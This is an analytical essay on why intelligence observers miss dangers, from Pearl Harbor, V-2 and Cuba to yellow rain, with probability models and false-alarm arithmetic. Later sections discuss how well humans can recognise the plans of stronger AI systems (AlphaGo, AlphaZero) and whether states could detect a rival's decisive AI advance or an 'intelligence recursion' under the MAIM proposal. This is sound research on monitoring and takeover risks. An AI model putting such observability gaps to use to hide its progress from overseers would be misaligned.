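| Explanation | What the records should show | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Missing idea | People with the evidence gave it a harmless meaning and did not seriously discuss the right one | A suggestion, with no new data |
| Organisation | Someone who would have understood the evidence never received it | Forwarding the file |
| Deception | The available evidence fitted the innocent reading about as well as the true one | A source the opponent did not control |
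| Unwillingness to act | Leaders received a clear warning and did little | More receptive leaders |

Past cases sometimes show whether one of these remedies works. At Al Kibar, photographs from inside the building resolved years of suspicion. In Israel, Siman-Tov proposed the right interpretation five days before the 1973 war, but his superior did not pass it on, so we don't know whether the research department would have listened. The department's treatment of the Soviet evacuation suggests that hearing the right interpretation might not have been enough.

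Even allowing for the rival explanations, the research department's misreading was a recognition failure, because the department had strong evidence and gave it a harmless meaning. The same is true of the German listeners' failure in France in 1940. They had the pulses themselves, the British had not disguised them, and identifying them did not require an unwelcome decision from any leader. Martini, who was higher up, had the right suspicion, so organisation may have played some part in that failure too.

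The records are probably biased towards the organisational explanation. An inquiry can find a cable that one agency failed to send to another and establish who opened it and when, but an interpretation that nobody considered leaves no document. Of the ten missed opportunities that the 9/11 Commission listed, five were failures to share information with another agency or its investigators, and only two were explicitly failures to recognise what information meant. Those proportions may be accurate, or they may partly reflect which kind of mistake is easier to find in the records.

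## Whether recognition gets harder as the capability gap widens

Whether recognition gets harder as the capability gap widens depends on which party is watching. An observer who lacks one idea can misread a signal, so he should misread more of them as he falls behind and his rival's work comes to depend on ideas he doesn't have. An observer who is pulling ahead keeps his old ideas and gains new ones, so any harm to his recognition must have another cause.

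### An observer who is behind

Suppose someone who knew no nuclear physics had walked round the calutron plant at Oak Ridge in 1944. To recognise it as part of a bomb project, he would have needed to know that uranium atoms come in different weights, that the lighter kind can sustain a chain reaction, and that a fast enough chain reaction causes an explosion. If he lacked even one of these ideas, he would have seen that the building was full of magnets but not understood what they were for.

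The argument that a wider gap makes this worse needs four premises:

1. Recognising an activity requires several separate ideas.
2. The further the observer falls behind, the more of these ideas he is likely to lack.
3. Lacking even one of them is enough to make him give the evidence a harmless meaning.
4. Nothing else alerts him in time.

In a simple model, recognition needs k ideas, and the observer has each one with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that he has all of them is pᵏ, which can fall quickly as k grows.

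| Ideas needed (k) | p = 0.90 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

An observer with p = 0.90 has nine-tenths of the relevant ideas on average, but only about one chance in eight of having all 20. A widening gap can lower that chance by adding ideas to the list or by making him less likely to have each one.

The figures are only an illustration. Nobody has counted how many ideas it takes to recognise a radar, and the answer depends on how finely one divides them. In the wartime cases, the German engineers of 1939 seem to have lacked only one idea, about wavelength, and the British rocket experts of 1943 only one, about fuel. These cases support the premise that a single missing idea can be enough to prevent recognition, but they are not evidence about cases that involve many ideas. An observer cannot do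 the calculation himself either, because he cannot list an idea he is unaware of.

### Why the model is probably too pessimistic

People tend to learn related ideas together. Someone who has studied nuclear physics probably has all three of the ideas needed at Oak Ridge, and someone who hasn't may have none. Suppose the 20 ideas are split evenly among four subjects, and the observer knows each subject either completely or not at all. If he has a 0.9 chance of knowing each subject, he has all 20 ideas with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, compared with 0.12 in the table, which treats the ideas as independent. Without any assumption about how the ideas depend on one another, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

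An observer can also recognise an activity by its effects without understanding their cause. A villager who has never heard of gunpowder learns a cannon's purpose when someone fires it. Such recognition comes too late if the first effect is a disaster, but most weapons are tested before they are used. Reports of trials from agents and prisoners helped British intelligence staff recognise the V-2 as a long-range rocket while the experts were still wrong about its fuel.

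Large projects leave familiar traces as well. The visitor to Oak Ridge could have noticed enormous buildings that used a lot of electricity and labour but shipped hardly any product. He would not have thought of a bomb, but he could have worked out that the American government wanted something very badly. Flerov, whose country was years behind, inferred the bomb project from the absence of fission papers in physics journals. He needed to know about fission to make that inference, and both sides already did.

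Leaving more traces can make a project easier to recognise, because the observer may need to understand only one of them. If he has a 0.3 chance of understanding each trace, his chance of understanding at least one is 0.83 with five traces and 0.97 with ten. A project that grows larger as it grows more sophisticated may therefore become easier to recognise, because it leaves more traces. These figures also assume independence, which a good cover story can undermine by explaining many traces at once, as the Egyptian exercise did in 1973 for the troops, the bridging equipment and the radio traffic.

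Observers also learn, and catching up on an idea is usually much easier than catching up on the technology that uses it. The Germans worked out what Chain Home was within weeks of picking up its pulses from France, and by 1943 they were using those pulses to track Allied aircraft. In the model, the observer gets one attempt, with the ideas he already has. That describes Tyler at Fort Shafter fairly well, but not an agency that can study the same signal for months.

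### An observer who is far ahead

An observer who is far ahead is more likely to have dismissed a method as obsolete than to be unaware of it, as American experts may have dismissed calutrons while Iraq was building them. A wider gap could make such dismissals more likely, because the observer would consider more methods obsolete and have fewer colleagues who had ever used them. These methods can still be dangerous, since a bomb made with outdated equipment can destroy a city.

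But returning to a dismissed idea is easier than thinking of a new one. In the invented example of the crackling signal, a hypothesis that started with a very low probability soon overtook its rivals, while one that started at zero stayed there. A more capable observer can also test more possibilities. If he wonders whether a rival is using an old kind of machine, he can calculate how much electricity it would need, look up photographs of his own country's version, or build one and measure it.

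A more advanced observer gets no benefit from his advantages if he never checks, and British signals officers nearly cancelled the search for the Knickebein beams. But there is no obvious reason for complacency to grow steadily with the gap. An observer slightly ahead may even be in more danger than one far ahead, because he naturally compares the rival's equipment with his own. Someone decades ahead knows he is looking at something old and may expect it to look strange. This is speculation, since none of the historical cases provides a comparison of observers with different leads over the same rival.

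### How long the danger takes to mature

Even if a wider gap does not make recognition harder, it can make slow recognition more costly:

time left to act = time the danger takes to mature − delay in understanding

Suppose an observer needs nine months to work out what he has seen. If the danger takes five years to mature, he still has more than four years to act. If it takes six months, he understands it three months too late. He is no worse at interpreting evidence in the second case, and may have made the same mistakes. This calculation overstates his chances because it leaves out the time he needs to respond.

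The British dispute over rockets shows that a slow danger can leave time to correct mistakes. Intelligence staff were wrong about the V-2's weight for about a year and still corrected the error before the first one fell on London. On the morning of Pearl Harbor, Tyler had roughly half an hour to correct his mistake.

The timing argument supports the claim about widening gaps only if a rival who is further ahead is also moving faster. This will often be true if the rival's better tools help make the next ones. But the rival may still have to wait for buildings and machinery, which an observer can watch arrive. The argument is strongest for a danger that depends on a new idea and needs little new construction.

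### Move 37

Games allow a cleaner test of a less capable observer, because every move is visible and only the player's plan is hidden. If the observer fails to recognize the plan, missing or unshared evidence can't be the reason.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul. Its best-known move was move 37 of the second game, which few experts would have considered. According to Google Arts & Culture, one commentator said he thought they were seeing an original move, and double-checked his screens in case there had been a mistake. Lockard had also suspected his equipment at first, thinking the radar at Opana might be faulty.

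Google, which owns DeepMind, put the chance that a human would have played the move at 1 in 10,000. That estimate measures how unusual the move was, not how hard it was to understand. Google gives the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee won, so a weaker player can also beat a stronger one with a move that hardly anyone would expect.

It is doubtful that move 37 decided the second game, though many people remember it that way. The blog post *stonefight at the goke corral* (2016) cites expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. He lost at move 211, after playing the last quarter of the game under one-minute limits and seeming to stumble for lack of time. AlphaGo's evaluation reportedly gave it a steady advantage during that phase, and the post asks who could check the human commentary.

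Observers who are less capable than the system they are watching have difficulty telling whether they have missed a danger. If the experts thought Lee was ahead and the program's evaluation favoured AlphaGo, the experts may have failed to recognise a danger on the board. Or they may have been right, and Lee may have lost mainly because he was short of time. Observers with no stronger authority to ask have to wait for the result, which does not always settle which reading was correct.

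### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A later experiment tested whether experts could learn ideas from a stronger player. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for chess ideas that human players did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

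They treated an idea as a direction in the program's internal numbers. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the continuation it preferred with others that it had explored and rated lower. If z⁺ is the list of internal numbers for a position in the preferred line, and z⁻ the list for the matching position in a worse one, they looked for a list of weights v such that

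v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step of the comparison. Among the lists that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to leave most of the weights at zero. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

This produced many candidates, most of which were familiar, useless or specific to one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tried teaching each idea to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know it. They kept an idea only if examples of it helped that version choose the right move in new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games accounted for those ideas no better than grandmasters' games did.

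One of the surviving ideas shows the difficulty the grandmasters faced. In one position, the grandmaster made the natural move for White, putting a bishop on e3. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop to g5, where Black could attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The detour, which looks pointless at first sight, tempts Black to advance the pawn, and this weakens the black king's defence. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing in that line.

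Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four ideas. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
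| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 ideas tested, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

The players had won world championship titles and ranked among the top 0.004% of rated players, so even some of the best human observers initially missed most of these moves. Their improvement after the lesson is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weaker. There were only four players, and no comparison group tried both sets of puzzles without the lesson. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set may have been easier for some players, and that the lesson may simply have encouraged them to look for odd moves. The researchers had also discarded ideas that another program could not learn, which made success more likely.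 The study shows that humans can probably learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but it does not establish how many they cannot learn.

Solving these puzzles was also harder than recognising a move that someone else has played. The players' comments suggest that they mostly followed the point once they saw AlphaZero's calculations. One comment called an idea "very nice" but hard to spot, and another called a plan "not natural". Seeing the calculations was like having a rival's stolen plans, whereas an intelligence analyst normally sees only the rival's moves, as in satellite photographs.

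The earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that after the lesson, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. Similarly, several of the strong players in Bilalić's third chess experiment mentioned a plan and then wrongly rejected it. The grandmasters already had the idea by then, so they would count as successes under the model with k ideas.

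AlphaZero's chess was also less foreign than its strength might suggest. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect many familiar human ideas in the program's internal numbers, although it had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. A rough measure of how many independent patterns each set contained was only about 5% higher for AlphaZero in the network layer where the difference was largest. Players who face the same board and rules evidently discover many of the same things. This weakens the premise that the weaker side lacks more and more of the stronger side's ideas as the gap widens, at least in a game whose rules both sides know.

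Players had also learned from AlphaZero just by watching it play. People who studied its games noticed, for example, that it often advanced the pawns at the edges of the board. Schut and colleagues object that such study finds only patterns for which people already have words. Hanson makes the same point about observation in another setting. The worry is reasonable, but a chess player can copy a useful pawn move without having a name for it.

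### Could a state recognise a decisive advance in AI?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published in March 2025, makes a proposal in which the safety of whole countries depends on recognising a rival's AI progress in time. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded an AI company. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that if one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of such AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and hope that the threat of sabotage would deter the attempt.

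The threat is useful only if rivals can tell such a bid from ordinary activity. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals often could. They consider espionage against AI projects fairly easy and expect the largest projects to be visible to satellites. They also propose inspections, so that states would not have to rely on spying alone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, which would let a well-resourced state obtain information that satellite images don't show.

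Jason Ross Arnold disputes this in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He agrees that states should watch computing power, chips and data centres, but thinks that better algorithms, new designs for AI models and more efficient use of data could matter just as much. These advances are much harder for an outsider to see than computing hardware.

| Evidence | What it can tell an outsider | What the outsider still has to infer |
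|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Roughly how much computing the rival can do | Whether they are developing a new system or serving ordinary customers |
| Chip purchases | How much more computing it could soon do | What it wants the chips for |
| Staff and their work | Where the rival is putting its effort | Whether the effort is succeeding |
| A released model | What the model can do | What the rival has not released |
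| Better algorithms | Usually nothing, without access to the laboratory | How much the rival gets out of each chip |

Missing the last row can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips and its rival has 25,000 of the same kind, but the rival's algorithms do eight times as much with each chip. The rival then has the equivalent of 200,000 chips. An observer who counted the chips correctly but assumed equal algorithms would think the state had four times its rival's capacity when it had only half.

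A state that stole an algorithm would still have to judge whether it worked. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) point out in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that a scientific breakthrough can be hard to distinguish from an error at the moment of discovery. Many supposed breakthroughs, such as cold fusion, do not survive independent testing. A state with plenty of chips could test the stolen algorithm by running it, but one that had fallen well behind might lack the computing power for a proper test. The capability gap could then hinder recognition even if the state's scientists understood every line.

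#### The DeepSeek surprise

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with leading American ones. According to Arnold, DeepSeek had spent considerably less than American developers of frontier models, needed much less infrastructure, and credited its success partly to better algorithms. The release shocked financial markets and the technology industry. Arnold quotes an article in *The Cipher Brief*, a security publication, which reported that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. The article inferred that American intelligence agencies had not properly warned them.

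Langan Riekhof and Lin call DeepSeek's release a strategic shock because it overturned an assumption that China could not produce advanced, globally competitive AI at scale. They compare it with Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which surprised Americans in 1957 because a country they considered backward had launched it first, not because anyone had thought satellites impossible. In both cases the observer knew the field well but misjudged what the rival could do in it. DeepSeek therefore belongs with Jones's examples of observers who were ahead, and is weak evidence about observers who lack the necessary concepts.

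It is also unclear whether anyone in the intelligence agencies failed to recognise what they had. Under the test used for Opana, a failure of recognition requires that they held evidence before January that supported the right reading. Some of that evidence was public, because DeepSeek had released the model on which it built R1, together with a technical report, in December 2024. But the politicians' surprise does not prove that analysts were surprised. Langan Riekhof and Lin themselves note that decision makers can be surprised even after a warning, because it came too early or they were busy with something more urgent. Arnold makes a better-supported point when he uses the case to show that spending and infrastructure are unreliable guides to progress.

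R1 was in one respect an easy case, because DeepSeek released it and anyone could test its capabilities without first working out how DeepSeek had made it. A state trying to win a decisive advantage in secret would have strong reasons not to release its model.

#### How much warning there would be

The most specific danger sign in the MAIM proposal is what its supporters call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and design their own successors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that works on AI risk, objects in *Refining MAIM* that the proposal's red lines are "unclear and unmonitorable". A recursion would be clear to someone inside the laboratory, but from outside, a data centre whose AI systems are doing research may look much like one whose systems are answering customers' questions.

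The critics also disagree about how far a rival could pull ahead. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford titled his essay on the scheme *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney question whether either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two countries were probably only months apart. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, an observer could misjudge a rival's latest advance and still have time to match it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

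David Abecassis argues that this could happen within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, which they consider plenty of time. But an observer who needs nine months to understand what he has seen would have 15 months to act if it took two years, and none if it took six months. Whether the warning is adequate depends on how quickly intelligence agencies can interpret an AI advance, which neither side estimates. The surprise over DeepSeek does not provide an estimate either, because much of the interpretation came from the public release.

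Hendrycks and Khoja reply more broadly that poor visibility would be a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not make Chinese or American laboratories easier to watch. However, deterrence relies on recognition more than some other policies do, because a state has to believe that its rivals will notice what it is doing. Their best answer is probably their case for inspections and other agreed checks, which would give observers some of the information they would otherwise have to infer. Arnold objected in August 2025 that the AI tools Hendrycks and Khoja hoped would help with verification did not yet exist.

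They also suggest that a rival would give other states ample confirmation of its intentions if it protected its data centres against sabotage and refused all demands for transparency. This would be strong evidence only if an innocent state behaved differently, but an innocent state also has good reasons to be secretive. It might fear theft, or fear that a nervous rival would bomb an ordinary data centre. Arnold expects both sides to use intense secrecy and perhaps false information, so an observer could easily see the same behaviour in a country with no such plans.

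A state can therefore see a threat that isn't there or miss one that is. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. In another, American agencies miss a powerful new model design and respond too late. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could push states into attacking early. A state that feared it could not recognise a decisive advance might strike at anything that resembled one, and so act on a false alarm.

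## How recognition can be improved, and the cost in false alarms

In 1941 British intelligence found a German radar it had never seen by first working out where the radar ought to be. In 1962 American photo interpreters recognised Soviet missiles in Cuba from shapes under canvas. Both groups had prepared in ways that most observers in the earlier cases had not. Methods meant to produce such successes reliably have done less well in tests. Observers who just demand less evidence can soon raise more alarms than anyone can check.

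### The speck at Bruneval

In February 1941 a British aircraft took the first low-level photograph of a German radar station on the Channel coast. At almost the same time, a British officer first picked up signals from such a station. These stations used the large Freya sets. Jones's section at the Air Ministry knew that the Germans also had a newer set called Würzburg, but did not know what it looked like. In *Scientific Intelligence*, Jones explained how his staff searched for it.

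The section's staff suspected that the Germans used the Würzburg radar to guide night fighters. They guessed that it might be too small to spot on an aerial photograph without help, but that the Germans would probably put it beside one of the larger radars, whose positions the section already knew. They therefore re-examined every photograph that showed a larger radar, looking for specks. They found one near the village of Bruneval in Normandy, so small that they had to compare several photographs to make sure it was not dust.

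Tony Hill, a reconnaissance pilot, heard about the speck before the section made an official request, and flew out to look. He reported something like a large electric bowl-fire (a household heater with a round reflector), but his camera had failed. He went back the next day and photographed it. In February 1942 British paratroopers raided the site, and an RAF radio mechanic, Flight Sergeant Cox, took the set apart in the dark and under fire.

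The guess could have been wrong at every stage, but little was at risk in the early ones. Searching old photographs took only time, and the British risked 120 men only after Hill's pictures had shown them what was there. The speck alone was almost useless as evidence, because photographs are full of specks, and it deserved attention only because it was where a Würzburg should have been.

### Missiles under canvas

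In May 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba secretly. American intelligence noticed a steep rise in Soviet arms shipments that summer. *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (War on the Rocks, 2017) explains that the aircraft, anti-aircraft missiles and secretive cargoes fitted a build-up for Cuba's own defence just as well as a nuclear one. On 19 September, about a week after the first nuclear missiles reached the island, the intelligence agencies issued an estimate that judged such a deployment unlikely.

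The analysts had considered missiles but underestimated their probability. Heitchue (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, writes that they expected Moscow to foresee how angrily the United States would react, and that they knew of no earlier case of Moscow basing such missiles abroad. Sherman Kent, who was responsible for the estimate, said afterwards that they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make such a mistake". Jones had warned against the same assumption about weapons, that an enemy will not do something foolish.

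Some refugees from Cuba and agents there described rockets more than 20 metres long. Keeley (2022) counts eight or ten significant reports in the second half of September, which persuaded the agencies to recommend sending a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, over western Cuba. But senior officials had kept U-2s away from the interior since 10 September for fear of the anti-aircraft missiles, and they approved the flight only on 9 October.

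On 14 October a U-2 took 928 photographs from 72,500 feet, and the film reached the National Photographic Interpretation Center in Washington the next morning. The pictures did not plainly show missiles. According to *Photo Interpreters Recall Cuban Missile Crisis* (White, 2012), the lead interpreter, Vincent DiRenzo, was sure of what he saw but found others hard to convince, because a layman could have taken the long, canvas-covered objects for almost anything. A memorandum that Alpha History reproduces lists 14 large tents, 15 smaller ones and 75 vehicles around the objects at one site and, at the other, four vehicles of an unusual design that crews could have used to raise a missile upright.

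The interpreters had good records to compare with these pictures. *13 Days Over Cuba* (2022), from NGA, the agency that inherited the centre's work, describes "black books" of photographs that attachés had taken of Soviet weapons at parades in Moscow. The centre also had missile manuals and details of how Soviet missile units set up in the field, both from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West. The interpreters could use measurements from these sources to compare an object under canvas with a known missile. A U-2 photograph from 29 August, in the National Security Archive's *Photo Gallery*, shows no construction at San Cristóbal, the area in question, so the equipment must have arrived after that. The interpreters identified the missile as the SS-4, which had a range of about 1,000 nautical miles, and President Kennedy learned of it the next morning.

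Soviet habits made the sites in Cuba easier to recognize. Heitchue notes that Soviet crews did not camouflage missile sites at home and gave little thought to doing so in Cuba. The anti-aircraft sites had an even more regular layout, shaped like a Star of David.

### What the successful observers had

Both groups knew a good deal about the rival's equipment, so they did not have to reason from how their own engineers would have built it. DiRenzo's team measured a Soviet missile and looked it up in a Soviet manual. The British experts who measured a German rocket in 1943 had instead assumed in their calculations that it used British fuel.

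They also knew roughly what they should see and where. The German listeners in France in 1940 had detected pulses at a wavelength of 12 metres but had no idea what sort of British equipment would produce them. Both groups working from photographs could get another one fairly quickly, so a wrong guess would not have lasted long.

Cuba was only a qualified success. War on the Rocks describes it as closer to a near-failure, because the missiles had been there for five weeks before anyone in American intelligence identified them. The manuals and parade photographs didn't help during those weeks because no U-2 had photographed the interior.

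### Methods that rank existing explanations

Jones's section routinely used a hypothesis to decide where to search. Its staff took bearings on the radio transmitters that controlled German night fighters, asked agents in those areas to look for radar stations, and sent aircraft to photograph whatever the agents found. By Jones's count, the section located about 740 radar stations in German-occupied Europe, and Allied ground forces later found no more than six that it had missed.

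Such a search finds only what the observer already has in mind. British intelligence staff also searched hard for the mortars that would supposedly launch the V-2. Expectations can influence the people who collect the evidence, too. In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a 1993 talk at CIA headquarters, Jones warned that a source who knows too much about what the staff already believe may unconsciously colour his reports to match. Clark recalls a contractor whose first question about a new analysis was what the CIA wanted his company to prove.

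After Cuba and similar experiences, American agencies developed written procedures to expose hidden assumptions. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, which Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst disregards evidence that fits every explanation equally well and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

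A simplified table for Cuba in late September 1962 might look like this.

| Evidence | Defensive weapons only | Nuclear missiles as well |
|---|---|---|
| Steep rise in Soviet shipments | consistent | consistent |
| Secretive cargoes with false papers | consistent | consistent |
| Anti-aircraft missile sites | consistent | consistent |
| No known Soviet nuclear missiles abroad before | consistent | inconsistent |
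| Reports of rockets over 20 metres long | inconsistent | consistent |

Removing the first three rows is useful because a large file on shipping can seem to support whatever the analyst already believes. That leaves one mark against each explanation. The answer now depends on how far the analyst trusts a refugee's description of a rocket, which cannot be determined from the table.

ACH has done poorly in experiments. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami compared analysts who had just been trained in ACH with others from the same intake who used no particular method. The 50 participants used statistics about four tribes to estimate the probability that a person belonged to each one. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel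 (2019) examined analysts' written work and found that those trained in ACH skipped some of its steps, with mixed evidence that it reduced bias towards a favoured hypothesis. An experiment by Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that ACH reduced this bias, but only in people with no professional experience of analysis.

Mandel and his colleagues got better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaging them across analysts. This cut the average error by 61%.

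The experiment with the tribes did not fully test ACH, because the participants received all four possibilities. Real analysts have to think of the possibilities themselves. Heuer advised them to start by collecting ideas from people with different outlooks, but the procedure cannot supply an idea that none of those people has. Observer A would still settle on noise if he used ACH, because long-wave radar would not be in his table. Averaging analysts' estimates does not help either if they have all left out the same explanation, because its average probability is still zero.

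### Methods that can add an explanation

Jones wanted interpreters who were separate from the technical experts and could overrule them. His clearest further example is British intelligence on chemical weapons, which was left to the experts at Porton, the country's chemical warfare establishment. They dismissed reports that the Germans had something called nerve gas. Jones thought this was probably because nobody at Porton knew how the materials behaved. An independent interpreter might have taken the reports more seriously. The idea was already in them, so he would not have had to think of it himself, and he could have stopped the experts from ruling it out.

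A red team is a group that an organisation asks to challenge its conclusions or to think like its opponent. Some red teams only argue against the prevailing view. The CIA's second team on Al Kibar did this, defending a possibility that was already under discussion. A team can add something new if it builds its own explanation from the raw evidence.

Experiments give some support to organised dissent. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of the research found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's recommendation than when they heard only the expert. But sincere disagreement seems to work better than assigned dissent. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that groups with a member who sincerely held a minority view produced more and better ideas than groups in which someone had been told to argue one. Most of the experiments used small laboratory tasks, so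 they are only a rough guide to an agency's work.

Two historical cases fit that finding. In December 1943 the American chiefs of staff suspected the Germans had tricked Britain into believing in the flying bomb, so they sent a Princeton mathematician, H. P. Robertson, to inspect Jones's evidence. Jones resented the visit, but the evidence convinced Robertson within an hour. In the early 1960s, Air Force analysts insisted a new Soviet missile, the SS-8, was very large, while CIA analysts insisted it was small. Clark writes that each side was looking for proof of its own view until an independent committee broke the deadlock. The missile appeared in a Moscow parade in 1964 and turned out to be small.

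Outsiders can also introduce errors. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, reassess Soviet strategy. The panel found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that it might have done so anyway. No such system came to light. Treating missing evidence as a sign of secrecy can make an explanation as hard to refute as observer A's explanation that the crackling was noise.

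Another approach is to log observations that nobody can explain. In 1981 Sandra Ford, a technician at the American Centers for Disease Control, handled requests for a rarely used drug against a type of pneumonia. She noticed that doctors were requesting it for young men with no known reason to be vulnerable, and she told her supervisor. Her observation helped alert the agency to what is now called AIDS. No single request would have shown the pattern, and she could see that something was wrong without having thought of a new disease.

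A log of this kind gives someone a reason to look for a new explanation, though it does not provide one. The defences built in Cuba would have been a suitable entry. According to Heitchue, the CIA's inspector general later concluded that analysts had never asked why anyone would build such costly defences against a vague threat of invasion, particularly when they would not stop a determined invader.

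Such logs do not seem to have been tested in experiments comparable to those on ACH, and they are likely to produce false alarms. Suppose one kind of oddity turns up at random, on average twice a month. Eight or more in a month would happen by chance only about once in 900 months, so eight would be worth investigating. But an agency that tracks 900 kinds of oddity should expect about one of them to reach an equally unlikely count by chance every month.

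### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose an agency watches 10,000 sites, of which 5 are dangerous, and its analysts flag 80% of the dangerous sites and 1% of the harmless ones. They will flag 4 dangerous sites and about 100 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 26 will be real.

After missing the fifth site, the agency might tell its analysts to be less demanding.

| | Dangerous sites flagged | Harmless sites flagged | Real alarms | All alarms |
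|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter standard | 80% | 1% | 4 | about 104 |
| Looser standard | 95% | 10% | about 5 | just over 1,000 |

The looser standard catches an average of 0.75 more dangerous sites and adds about 900 false alarms, or roughly 1,200 false alarms for each additional dangerous site found. This tradeoff may be good if checking a site means looking at one more photograph, but terrible if it means bombing the site.

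Following Jones's advice to use more channels of observation can change these numbers. He pointed out that an opponent may block or fake some channels but will struggle to do so consistently in all of them. Suppose the agency has two independent channels, such as photographs and radio intercepts, each with the same detection and false-alarm rates as the stricter standard, and raises an alarm only when both flag a site. It then catches 64% of the dangerous sites, or 3.2 on average, and flags only about one harmless site among the 10,000, so about three in four alarms are real.

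The gain depends on the channels being independent. If one channel wrongly flags half of the harmless sites that the other wrongly flags, perhaps because both rely on the same informer, the number of false alarms rises from 1 to about 50. Requiring two flags also causes the agency to miss more dangerous sites.

Using the channels in sequence is often better. The agency can apply the looser standard first, when checking takes little effort, and then examine only the flagged sites with an independent method that meets the stricter standard. It still catches 3.8 of the 5 dangerous sites and is left with about 10 false alarms instead of 100. In Cuba, reports from refugees and agents provided the first check and U-2 flights the second. The reports alone would have been a poor basis for action. War on the Rocks cites a review that found American intelligence had received more than 200 reports of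 missiles or atomic weapons in Cuba before January 1962, months before Khrushchev thought of sending any.

Agencies sometimes choose their standard in reaction to an attack. Clark writes that some American analysts warned in the early 1960s that Soviet anti-ship missiles threatened the US Navy. Few took the threat seriously until these missiles sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967. Many defence officials then began calling the whole surface fleet "sitting ducks".

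### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal poisons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Refugees from Laos had described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that made people ill, and an American laboratory had found fungal toxins on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. If the charge was true, the Soviet Union had broken international agreements on chemical and biological weapons.

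Other scientists found that the yellow spots in the samples were full of pollen. American officials suggested that the attackers had added it to help the poison reach people's lungs. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley argued more simply that the spots were droppings from wild honeybees, which fly out in large numbers in South-East Asia to defecate, producing a yellow shower. The pollen came from local plants and had lost its protein, as it would after passing through a bee. British and American military laboratories that tested further samples did not confirm the toxins.

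Most scientists who have studied the spots accept that they were bee droppings. The United States never formally withdrew the accusation, and Katz and Singer argued in 2007 that the refugees' accounts and medical evidence still pointed to some kind of attack. Bee droppings explain the spots better than they explain all the reports of illness.

This false recognition seems to have had the same cause as many recognition failures, which is that the officials were missing an explanation, though this time a harmless one. While they were choosing only between a chemical attack and an invention by the refugees, the physical spots counted in favour of an attack. Considering more explanations can therefore reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers, provided that some of them are innocent. Here, an expert on bees could supply an innocent explanation, but an agency investigating chemical weapons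 would have been unlikely to consult one.

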